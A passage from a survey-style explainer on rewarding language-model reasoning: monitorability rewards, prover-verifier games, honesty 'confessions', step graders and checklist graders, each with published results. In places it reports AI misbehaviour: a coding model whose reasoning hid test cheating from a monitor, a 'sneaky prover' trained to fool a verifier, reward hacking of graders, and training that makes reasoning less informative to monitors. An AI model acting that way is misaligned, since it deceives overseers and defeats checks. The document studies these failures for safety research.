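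Anwar and colleagues add two safeguards. They cap the reward for responses that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the others. They also penalise the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different outputs, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by giving ordinary words new meanings that no reader would know. Training uses no monitor, so the model gets no feedback on how to evade one.

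In one experiment, the researchers first trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A judge model scored its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and clarity, and the average score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new reward recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which was not part of this training, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

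They also worked with a smaller coding model whose reasoning rarely showed when its programs cheated on tests. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length alone brought detection to 3.9%, so longer reasoning explains little of the gain.

Rewarding monitorability does not teach a model to reason well. When simplifying 16/64, a model that writes "cancel the 6s" and then does so can earn as much as one that divides the top and bottom by 16. Monitorability can improve because the model describes its existing method more openly or because it switches to another method, and the reward does not distinguish between the two. This reward may suit a developer who wants private reasoning to be informative, but it would not reliably reduce false positives.

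### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to grade only the text that readers see, not the model's private reasoning. In 2024, Kirchner and Chen did this at OpenAI with a *prover-verifier game* on grade-school mathematics. A small model, the verifier, estimates how likely a solution's answer is to be right. A larger model, the prover, writes the solutions. Its prompt makes it either a helpful prover, which tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, or a sneaky prover, which tries to get incorrect ones accepted.

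In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to recognise which solutions from earlier rounds were correct, then train the prover by reinforcement learning against the improved verifier. A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that does not, and among those that fit, more convincing solutions get higher rewards. For example, a solution that fits could get 1 plus the verifier's score, and any other solution could get 0. A helpful prover would then get 1.9 for a right answer that the verifier scored at 0.9, 1.2 for one scored at 0.2, and 0 for a wrong answer. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler and the verifier became harder to fool.

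Training the helpful prover to be clear to the small verifier also made its solutions clearer to people. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than a model trained only for right answers, a gap Kirchner and Chen call a "legibility tax". The gap narrowed in later rounds but did not close.

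The game is also limited as a way to prevent false positives, because the verifier's training labels depend on whether the final answer is right. Those labels would count cancelling the 6s in 16/64 as a correct solution. Checking the argument itself requires a different kind of grader, such as one that marks a proof against a checklist.

### Rewarding an honest report

In December 2025 OpenAI described a method called "confessions", in which the model answers first and then writes a separate report about what it did. A grader scores the report for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Suppose a model gets full marks for the answer 1/4 and then admits that it cancelled the 6s. If the admission reduced those marks, training would discourage such admissions. With separate rewards, the model keeps its marks for the answer and is also rewarded for honesty.

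This works only if the grader can tell an honest report from a false one, which may require access to the private reasoning or a record of the model's actions. The model may also be mistaken about its own methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was about how it adds numbers, and grading it for honesty would not give it better access to those methods. The method also does not discourage the cancelling, because the answer still receives its full reward.

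Anthropic used a related exercise to train Mythos Preview. In some of the tasks, the transcript already contained misbehaviour when the model took over, and Anthropic trained the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. Anthropic did not reward the model for completing the task, because doing so could have encouraged subtler versions of the same misbehaviour.

### Whether grading visible text spares the private reasoning

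Grading only the visible text can still affect the private reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights usually produce both, so training that makes answers look good may also change the reasoning. Also, if raters see the private reasoning when they compare answers, their preferences about it can influence a reward model that reads only the answers.

Redwood Research says such *spillover* occurs, and thinks it may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of indirect training pressure. Greenblatt thinks one likely cause is that these models do not clearly separate private reasoning from answers, and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. This is an informed outsider's guess, and no published comparison of the two companies'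 training methods has tested it.

Even after a developer stops grading private reasoning, its new models may pick up habits from older models whose reasoning was graded. Early in its training, Mythos Preview imitated transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says that some of the earliest models in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

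The hint experiment suggests that spillover is at least incomplete, because the private reasoning often mentioned an influence that was missing from the answer. But comparing two texts from a model after training cannot show how much training changed either one. A more direct test would train two copies of a model with the same outcome reward and grade the visible text of only one. If a monitor then caught less misconduct by reading the graded copy's private reasoning, spillover would be the likely cause.

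Using separate models might avoid part of the problem. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may need to train another model to translate reasoning into text that monitors can read. The decoupled prover-verifier game already uses separate models for solving and rewriting. If the two share no weights, grading the rewritten text cannot directly change the solver. The rewritten solution might still leave out a shortcut the solver took.

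The best text to grade depends on what the developer wants from it:

| Purpose | What to grade | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Teach better steps on hard problems | Private reasoning, or the steps of the shown working if overseers rely on the private reasoning | The grader cannot tell whether the written steps produced the answer |
| Give students or auditors solutions that they can check | Shown working | Accuracy may fall, and the model may have used another method |
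| Catch misconduct by reading private reasoning | Answers only, with regular tests that no grader sees the reasoning | Spillover can still make the reasoning less informative |
| Make private reasoning more informative | Private reasoning, scored by how well it predicts the output | Invalid reasoning can score as well as valid reasoning |
| Find out about faults that the answer does not show | A separate report with its own reward | The grader must recognise false reports, and the model may not know what it did |

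## Grading a solution step by step

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by calculating 64 ÷ 16 = 5 and then writing 1/5. Only the division is wrong, but a single grade for the whole solution would not show this. A *step grader*, which researchers usually call a process reward model, is a model that scores each step separately.

Developers use step graders to choose among answers and to train the solver, the model that writes the solutions. To choose an answer, they have the solver attempt a problem many times and keep the attempt that the grader scores best, which leaves the solver unchanged. To train the solver, they use the scores to make some steps or solutions more likely in future. The grader's errors matter more in training. Choosing the best of 100 attempts will sometimes favour one that the grader overrates, but a solver in training can learn to write more overrated solutions.

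### Splitting the solution

Uesato and colleagues treated each line of a solution as a step, which suits grade-school problems with one short calculation per line. For longer solutions, developers often split the text at blank lines. This can separate a phrase such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces, leaving a grader little to assess in either piece.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, taught the solver to divide its own solutions into steps. They first had a larger model divide solutions according to a set of rules. Each step should have one purpose and one unbroken line of reasoning, and a new step should begin when the solution enters a new phase, such as checking the result. They then fine-tuned the solver on the divided solutions. For a 7-billion-parameter solver, the average number of steps fell from 9.9 to 6.8, while accuracy on MATH500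 stayed at 73.3%. The team did not try this on models that write long private reasoning. Splitting such reasoning at blank lines typically gives more than 150 pieces of about 30 tokens each.

### What a label means

A step grader learns from labelled steps, but researchers define the labels differently. Uesato and colleagues asked people to find the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. A "correct" label therefore means that the solution is sound up to that point. In the example above, "so the answer is 1/5" would count as incorrect even though it follows from the line before.

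In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues added a neutral label for unclear cases, such as a step that is technically valid but unhelpful. *VersaPRM* (2025) sorts steps into good, OK and bad. A good step is correct, easy to verify and a sensible thing to try, even if the approach later fails. A correct step that only repeats the question is rated OK. A step that takes a lot of effort to verify is rated bad, so these labels partly measure how easy an explanation is to check.

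The choice affects how a grader treats self-correction. A solver might write 64 ÷ 16 = 5, notice that 16 × 5 is 80, and change the result to 4. Under Uesato and colleagues' rule, the correction still counts as incorrect because it comes after a major mistake. *VersaPRM* allows a step that fixes an earlier mistake to count as good.

Labels can also measure how much a step changes the chance of reaching the right answer, which is called progress. A program can estimate this without checking the step's logic.

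### Training the grader

The simplest step grader is a classifier. It reads the problem and the solution up to some step, then outputs a probability r that the step deserves a positive label. Training reduces the loss

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

where y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. If the grader gives a wrong step a probability of 0.9, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Lowering the probability to 0.1 reduces the loss to about 0.1. Developers must also decide how to combine the step scores, which affects both uses of the grader.

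Many experiments compare a step grader with an *answer-trained grader*, which learns to predict whether the final answer is right, so nobody has to label any steps. Both graders can be the same kind of model.

### Uesato and colleagues, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of step and answer feedback on a language task. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and a solver with 70 billion parameters. After cleaning, their human labels covered 9,856 steps in 1,560 solutions.

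Their best-known comparison was between two solvers trained without a grader. The first learned to imitate human-written solutions, which the team counts as step feedback because it supervises every line. The second learned from its own attempts that reached the right answer. Each solver attempted every test problem 96 times, and the team took its most common answer. The two had similar shares of wrong answers (22.3% and 23.5%). The second solver needed far less human-written text but made more reasoning errors. In one solution, it reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

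The team then used graders to choose among the 96 attempts, without changing the solvers:

| How the solver learned | How the team chose | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts with right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own attempts with right answers | Answer-trained grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
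| Human-written solutions | Answer-trained grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The last column comes from human ratings of 200 solutions per system, and the raters often disagreed. The 11.4% figure would be 4.8% if both raters had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is therefore too small to show that step labels produced a better grader.

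The answer-trained grader may have done so well because it had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

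They also used graders to train the solver. In the step version, the solver proposed 96 candidates for each next step, the grader picked one, and the solver continued from there. The team then fine-tuned the solver on the finished solutions. The effect of training alone shows up when the solver gets a single attempt and no grader chooses for it:

| Training after imitating human solutions | Wrong final answers on one attempt |
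|---|---|
| None | 41.1% |
| Keep attempts with right answers | 35.0% |
| Keep the steps that the step grader prefers | 34.4% |
| Keep the attempts that the answer-trained grader prefers | 31.2% |

In this experiment, a solver that had started from good human solutions gained barely more from the step grader than from answer checking. When a grader was also used to choose among 96 attempts at the end, reasoning errors were between 3.4% and 3.8% after all three kinds of training.

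### Lightman and colleagues, 2023

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved to the harder problems of the MATH benchmark and collected far more step labels, about 800,000, in a dataset called PRM800K. To make good use of the labellers' time, they prioritised wrong solutions that an earlier grader had rated highly.

They tested the step grader by having it choose from up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 problems. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6% for picking the most common answer. They repeated the test on more than 200 new questions from recent school exams in physics, chemistry and calculus and from two mathematics competitions. On these questions, the step grader was right 72.9% of the time and the answer-trained grader 63.8%.

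The team used both graders only to choose among answers, not to train the solver, so none of these results show that step rewards make a better solver.

The team had also trained the two graders on different solutions. In a smaller experiment, it trained graders on the same solutions and used its large step grader in place of human labellers. Step labels still gave better results.

Lightman and colleagues may have reached a different result from Uesato and colleagues because they used different problems. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) also found that step graders had a larger advantage on MATH than on GSM8K. They suggest that GSM8K solutions have so few steps that a grader trained on final answers works well enough. Lightman and colleagues also had many more labels, which may also have contributed to the difference.

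### Estimating labels by continuing the solution

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues labelled each step automatically. They cut the solution off after the step, had a model finish it several times, and counted how many continuations reached the known answer. The step's *soft* label is the share that did, and its *hard* label is 1 if at least one did and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model simplifying 16/64 continues eight times from each of these first steps:

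| First step | Continuations reaching 1/4 | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both numbers to get 8/32 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| Work out that 64 ÷ 16 = 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Cancel the 6s to get 1/4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Subtract 15 from both numbers to get 1/49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

In half of the continuations from 64 ÷ 16 = 5, the model computes that 16 × 5 is 80, corrects the error and answers 1/4. The wrong division therefore gets the same hard label as the correct first step. Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 is also invalid, but it gives 1/4 immediately, so the continuations have no wrong result to correct and the step gets a higher soft label than the correct one.

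More continuations can make hard labels worse. If a model recovers from a wrong step with probability q, the chance that at least one of N continuations does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N. With q = 0.1, this is 34% for four continuations, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. Wang, Li and colleagues checked their labels against human judgments of 160 GSM8K steps. Hard labels agreed with the human judgments 86% of the time with four continuations, and less often with more. Soft labels got closer to the human judgments as N grew, but graders trained on them performed about the same.

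The 86% may be too high for new problems. The labels became markedly worse when Wang, Li and colleagues removed the questions behind those 160 steps from the training data of the model writing the continuations.

Progress labels compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it. Xiong and colleagues tried labelling a step good if the rate after it divided by the rate before it was above a threshold, 0.7 for their larger model. Suppose seven of eight continuations from the bare question reach 1/4. The wrong division lowers the rate from 0.875 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.57, so the rule correctly marks it as bad. Cancelling the 6s gives a ratio of 1.14, so it still passes.

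Another of their rules adds a bonus or penalty for progress to the success rate. It measures progress as the change in the solver's chance of success when it gets four tries and keeps the best. The wrong division lowers that chance from nearly 100% to 94%. With the weight of 0.8 that the team used for its larger model, the penalty is only 0.05. Subtracting this from the success rate of 0.5 leaves 0.45. Any step with a total above zero counts as good under this rule, so the wrong division does too.

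Continuation labels also lose a possible safety benefit of grading steps. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that is rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction and might learn to change what they want. If people graded each action on its merits, later changes in users' preferences would not affect that action's reward. Continuation labels score a step by its eventual result, which restores the incentive to change those preferences.

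### What the automatic labels achieved

Wang, Li and colleagues had graders pick one of 256 solutions to each problem, and repeated this for several solvers. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solver, the step grader chose correctly on 93.2% of GSM8K problems and 44.5% of MATH500 problems, compared with 91.8% and 40.4% for a grader trained on final answers. Training on the automatic labels also produced a grader that chose better than one trained on PRM800K, but PRM800K is a quarter of the size and labels solutions from a different solver, related to GPT-4.

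To test training, they used a step grader to reward a smaller solver, Mistral-7B, at the end of each step. They then measured its accuracy on a single attempt:

| Training of Mistral-7B | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial fine-tuning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuning on its own solutions with right answers | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer-trained grader | 81.8% | 31.3% |
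| Reinforcement learning with a step grader | 84.1% | 33.0% |

This is better evidence for step rewards than the 2022 experiment gave. However, the answer-only reinforcement learning in the table used a grader's guess about whether the answer was correct instead of a program that checks it, so the results do not show whether step rewards beat the outcome rewards DeepSeek later used for R1.

The step grader also became less useful as the solver improved. Before this training, the grader's choice among 256 attempts on MATH500 was right 37.3% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the most common answer. After training, the grader's choice was right 41.1% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the most common answer. Wang, Li and colleagues think the original grader was no longer good enough for the stronger solver, and suggest retraining the two in turn.

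### A judge that reasons before grading

Xiong and colleagues trained a judge model to analyse each step of a solution before scoring it. The model reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, then writes an analysis that ends with "positive" or "negative". During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 if this verdict matches the label estimated from 16 continuations, and 0 otherwise. The analysis itself is not graded, so the judge is trained with an outcome reward.

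They tested it on ProcessBench, a set of 3,500 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The score combines accuracy on solutions with right final answers and accuracy on those with wrong ones, in a way that gives zero to a grader that passes everything. The best judge with 7 billion parameters scored 61.9, or 64.1 with a majority vote over eight of its verdicts. A classifier trained on the same labels scored 39.7.

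To see where the gain came from, the team removed parts of the method. These results are for the version trained on the ratio rule:

| Grader with 7 billion parameters | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Classifier, trained by supervised fine-tuning | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning before the verdict | 60.5 |
| The same, without balancing the labels | 47.9 |

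Balancing means using equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Without it, the judge drifted towards labelling every step correct. Reasoning helped a judge with 1.5 billion parameters much less, raising its score only from 34.3 to 36.2.

The judge checked each step as the solver wrote it, to help choose among answers. When it rejected a step, the solver tried again, up to five times. For the larger solver, this raised average accuracy on two mathematics tests from 57.4% to 63.3%, compared with 61.5% for the best classifier.

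The judge picked the solution with the best average step score among those with right answers, and the team fine-tuned the solver on these picks. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.0%, compared with 60.9% when the team selected by the answer alone. The team did not use the judge's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a solver could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Producing the labels with the larger solver took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, and training the judge took another five.

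Xiong and colleagues usually started the judge and the solver from the same base model, which could make the judge lenient. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference*, Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) had three models critique their own and each other's solutions, matched to have the same problems and final answers. They took the share of wrong solutions that a model passed and subtracted the share of correct ones that it failed. For Qwen2-7B, the difference was 66 percentage points on its own solutions and 2.5 on Mistral's. Mistral was lenient on all three models' solutions, with differences above 80 points.

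All three models judged text more leniently when they assigned it a higher probability, meaning it was closer to what they would have written themselves. Tian and colleagues reduced the bias by giving more weight in training to verdicts that went against it, such as failing a solution written in a familiar style. The bias would be especially troublesome if the judge supplied training rewards, because a solver could raise its score by imitating the judge's style.

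### Why DeepSeek rejected step graders

DeepSeek had direct experience of step graders, since some of its staff had worked on *Math-Shepherd*. It nevertheless abandoned them early in developing R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the reasons that DeepSeek gave:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define a small enough step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling does not scale.
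- Rewarding a solver with a model's scores "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the solver learns to raise its score without reasoning better. Retraining the grader to keep up makes the whole process more complicated.

These objections are mainly about training. *DeepSeek-R1* accepts that step graders are good at ranking finished answers, but reports that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation they required. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's last stage of training did use learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, but kept rule-based rewards for reasoning.

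*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives another argument for DeepSeek's choice. R1 learned to go back and correct itself under outcome rewards, and the guide argues that rewarding every step would have prevented this. That is plausible if the grader marks down everything after the first mistake, but less convincing if its labels can reward a correction, as *VersaPRM*'s can.

### Replies since 2025

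*StepWiser* partly answers the objection about defining steps, at least for ordinary mathematical solutions. In some other fields, the text already comes in steps. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, trains a grader on annotated steps of biological laboratory protocols. When a model answers questions by searching documents, a step can involve both reasoning and evidence, so *PRO-Step* (2026) grades whether each step's logic is valid and whether the retrieved passages support it.

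Judging the steps remains difficult. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that step graders usually fail on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. The *StepWiser* judge scored 52.4 on the hardest part of ProcessBench, where the *Math-Shepherd* grader scored 23.8, but this was still well below its 72.4 on the GSM8K part.

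Better labels may help. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) cites a finding that labels from a judge model produce better training data than continuation does. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) generates step labels from planning problems, in which fixed rules determine what each action does. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with a program that checks each operation against a declared specification. It argues that a learned step grader brings back the "gameability and opacity" that answer checks had removed. Such a program can only check what someone has specified in advance, which limits its use on free-form explanations.

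Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *P2S*, avoid a separate grader by using the solver's own probabilities. They show the solver the right answer and have it write several reference solutions, then keep the one that makes that answer most probable. When the solver later attempts the question without help, each step earns a reward for making the rest of the reference solution easier to write:

r = max over s of [log π(s | q, p) − log π(s | q, p_masked)]

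Here q is the question, p is the attempt so far, s is a remaining part of the reference solution, and π is the solver's probability of writing s. The second term repeats the calculation with the attempt masked, so that phrases do not earn a reward merely for being common. If the attempt raises the probability of s from 0.02 to 0.08, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39.

Zhong and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on reading comprehension and medical questions. But the solver is given the answer before it writes the reference solution, and the filter only checks that the solution makes this answer likely. If the reference contains a miracle step, attempts that lead towards that step will earn rewards.

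None of this removes the danger of reward hacking, so several methods limit when step rewards count. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using a step grader as the main reward and makes its step rewards depend on a verifier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that, on programming tasks, rewards good reasoning only if the final program is correct. Zhong and colleagues do nearly the opposite and use step rewards only when none of the solver's attempts has the right answer. This gives the solver something to learn from on hard questions but leaves false positives uncorrected, because a single right answer turns off the step rewards.

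### Practice in 2026

Where a program can check the answer, published methods for training reasoning models still usually start with outcome rewards, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* treats learned step rewards as a supplement. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that rewarding plausible-looking steps can teach the solver to sound right while making it less reliable.

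Choosing among answers is an easier task for step graders, and Lightman and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both found clear gains from using them this way. A system can also use the scores to decide when not to answer. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of questions on which the step grader was least confident, the error rate on the remaining questions fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

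## Scoring a whole explanation against a checklist

A solution can go wrong by leaving something out, such as a case it never considers. The steps it does contain may all be correct, so a step grader may pass every one. A grader that reads the whole solution can look for the missing case, provided it has a standard to compare the solution with. Researchers have tried four kinds:

| Standard | Who writes it | What the grader does |
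|---|---|---|
| Checklist for one problem | Usually a strong language model | Awards points for each criterion |
| Reference explanation | An expert, such as a tutor | Measures how similar the new explanation is |
| People's reasons | Annotators who judged the same text | Counts how many of their reasons the model also gives |
| General marking rules | Researchers, once for all problems | Looks for flaws and gives an overall mark |

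General marking rules can be reused for every problem, but the grader must then work out what a good solution to each problem should contain.

### A sample checklist

The table below gives a possible ten-point checklist for simplifying 16/64 and uses it to score two solutions. One cancels the 6s and answers 1/4. The other divides the top and bottom by 16 but miscalculates 64 ÷ 16 as 5, so it answers 1/5. Each ends with the statement that its fraction has no common factors left.

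| Criterion | Points | Cancels the 6s | Divides by 16, with a slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a number that divides both 16 and 64, or another valid way to simplify | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Carries this out correctly on the top (2 points) and the bottom (2 points) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Shows that the resulting fraction cannot be simplified further | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaches 1/4 by steps that justify it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
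| Total | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The cancelling solution would earn the full outcome reward but gets only 2 points on the checklist, while the solution with the wrong answer gets 6. Whether a wrong answer earns more reward overall than a right one depends on how the developer combines the outcome and checklist scores.

The criteria need careful wording. If the second were only "simplifies the top and bottom", a lenient grader could give the cancelling solution 4 more points. The criteria also shouldn't mention the number 16, because a solution that halves both numbers four times is just as good.

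### Mang and colleagues' grader

Mang and colleagues built a grader that works this way, in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point checklist for each training problem. Its instructions banned vague terms such as "rigor" and "clear thinking", and asked for criteria that a grader could observe and that any valid method could meet. Some criteria targeted the kinds of false positive that the team had found in its audit. To catch miracle steps, for example, a checklist had to require explicit links between steps. The team dropped problems that Gemini itself got wrong.
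2. Gemini used the checklists to score solutions from 0 to 10. Some of the solutions came from a small model and others from Gemini. When people checked 1,320 of these scores, they found 12 too high and 7 too low.
3. The team trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict Gemini's scores, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 − |predicted score − Gemini's score|/10, so predicting 7 when Gemini had given 9 earned 0.8.

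The small grader uses little enough compute to score every attempt a solver makes in training. A new problem needs only one call to Gemini, to write its checklist.

The team compared three ways of spotting false positives. The checklist grader had an F1 score of 0.693, compared with 0.381 for a step grader and 0.549 for a plain verifier, a 4-billion-parameter model given only a description of the six kinds of false positive. Only the checklist grader was trained on Gemini's scores for this kind of data, so the comparison was not quite like for like. Among the solutions that the checklist grader gave full marks, 17.6% were still false positives.

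The team then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter solver on about 9,000 problems. One received an outcome reward and the other received the checklist score instead:

| | Outcome reward | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
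| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The solver trained on checklist scores produced more correct answers and more solutions that were sound, even though its reward included no separate check of the answer.

Harmless errors became more common, which the team attributes to longer solutions with more room for slips. One problem was to find where a point started, given its position after repeated rounds of a three-operation process. The answer-trained solver confused single operations with whole rounds, and got the right answer only because two rounds return any point to its starting position. The other solver proved that fact and used it, then made a slip while checking its answer.

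Padding solutions to make them longer could also be a way to get higher scores from the grader. Mang and colleagues argue against this, because longer solutions were slightly less likely to be correct and sound (a correlation of −0.24). But harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which could produce this correlation even if padding did raise scores.

Human labels suggest a smaller improvement than the headline figures. The doctoral students rejected the reasoning behind 38% of the answer-trained solver's right answers and 33% of the other solver's. The number of sound solutions rose by about 21%, from 251 to 304. Verified Pass@1024 can rise much faster because it needs only one sound attempt per problem. The error counts in the table also leave out flawed solutions that got full marks from Gemini on the checklist, so they cover only faults that checklists can detect.

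Gemini wrote the checklists, scored the training examples and determined which solutions counted towards Verified Pass@N. This could have favoured the solver trained on its scores, but the human labels provide some evidence against that. By those labels, Gemini wrongly rejected 17% of that solver's sound solutions and 16% of the other solver's.

It is harder to tell whether the checklists themselves helped. The solver might have improved just as much from Gemini's judgments in some other form. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this, but say a full comparison would cost too much because scoring each step with Gemini would take about 200 calls per problem. A cheaper test seems possible. The team could have Gemini give each second-stage solution a single score without a checklist, then train another small grader on those scores. This would take about as many calls as the second stage did.

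### Similarity to a reference explanation

A much simpler grader compares an explanation with a good one that an expert has already written. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, tried this on questions from the entrance exam for Italian medical schools, which come with explanations by tutors. They used a small language model to turn each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward was

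r = 4 × [cos(v, t) − cos(v, a)]

where v is the vector of the new explanation, t that of the tutor's explanation and a the average for a random set of explanations. The cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Explanations of exam questions all resemble one another to some extent, so the second term removes the credit that any explanation would get. If the cosines are 0.92 and 0.74, the reward is 0.72.

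The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this reward, plus rewards for the right answer and the right format. For comparison, it trained other copies with a reward for sharing words with the tutor's text or with a score from a judge model. Three other models then chose between pairs of explanations, and the team turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

| Reward for the explanation | Elo rating | Accuracy |
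|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | 1554 | 58.1% |
| Shared words | 1507 | 58.0% |
| Judge model's score | 1481 | 58.0% |

A gap of 47 points means the judges would prefer the higher-rated model's explanation about 57% of the time. Accuracy was practically the same for all three rewards, so the better explanations did not come with better answers. Pappone and colleagues got similar accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning.

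This kind of grader is fast, but it does not check logic. An explanation that copies the tutor's but gets one step wrong may still have a very similar vector, while a valid explanation that uses a different method may score lower. The grader works better for questions with one standard explanation than for problems with many possible solutions.

### Training judges on people's reasons

Developers often train assistants using a judge model that reads two responses to a request and picks the better one. They usually train the judge with an outcome reward, which depends on whether it picks the response people preferred. The judge's verdict is its answer, and the reasons it gives are its explanation. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how often judges' reasons match people's.

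In one example, a user asks for short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. Annotators noted that response A left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that response B left out the idea of playing in advance. The annotators preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. However, o3 made three of the annotators' four points, while o3-mini made none. o3-mini praised B for its emojis and for a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it didn't count the characters in either response.

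To measure this across many examples, the team used a public dataset in which annotators explain their preferences. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and removed the vague ones. Another model then compared each point with each of the judge's reasons and scored from 0 to 1 how well the reason covered the point.

A program then matches the judge's reasons to the annotators' points, using each at most once, so that the total score is as high as possible. Agreement is this total divided by the number of annotators' points. The one-to-one rule prevents a judge from getting credit several times for one broad remark. Suppose the annotators made three points and the judge said only that A ignores the instructions, which scores 0.5 against each point. The rule lowers agreement from 1.5/3, or 0.5, to 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

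The best of 19 leading models scored only about 0.4 on this scale for agreement with the annotators. The results were almost the same when a very different model compared the reasons. However, agreement with the annotators is an imperfect measure of validity, because a judge gets no credit for finding a real flaw that they missed.

For training, Wang and colleagues turned the matches into a reward called average precision:

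AP = (1/H) × Σ P(k), summed over each position k where the judge's reason has a match

Here H is the number of annotators' points, and P(k) is the share of the judge's first k reasons that have a match. Suppose there are four points and the judge gives five reasons. If its first, third and fourth reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.60. If its third, fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36. The judge therefore earns a higher reward by putting its best reasons first. However, reasons after the last match do not lower the reward, and the team did not limit the length of the list during training, so a judge could add guesses at the end.

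The team multiplied this reward by the outcome reward and compared the result with training on the outcome reward alone:

| | Before training | Outcome reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on data like the training data | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Agreement on creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 18% | 62% | 0.05% |

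Answer-only training made the judge's reasons worse, but this did not show in its outcome reward, which stayed close to the other judge's throughout training. The judge seems to have learned to check superficially because doing so led to the right verdict about as often as careful checking.

The reasons reward prevented this decline, but its benefits carried over only weakly to creative writing, where the judge's agreement rose from 0.239 before any training to 0.253.

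Verdicts on other tests improved more clearly. Wang and colleagues trained judges of two sizes and tested them on two benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, code and general knowledge:

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Outcome reward only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | Both rewards | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| 30 billion parameters | Outcome reward only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
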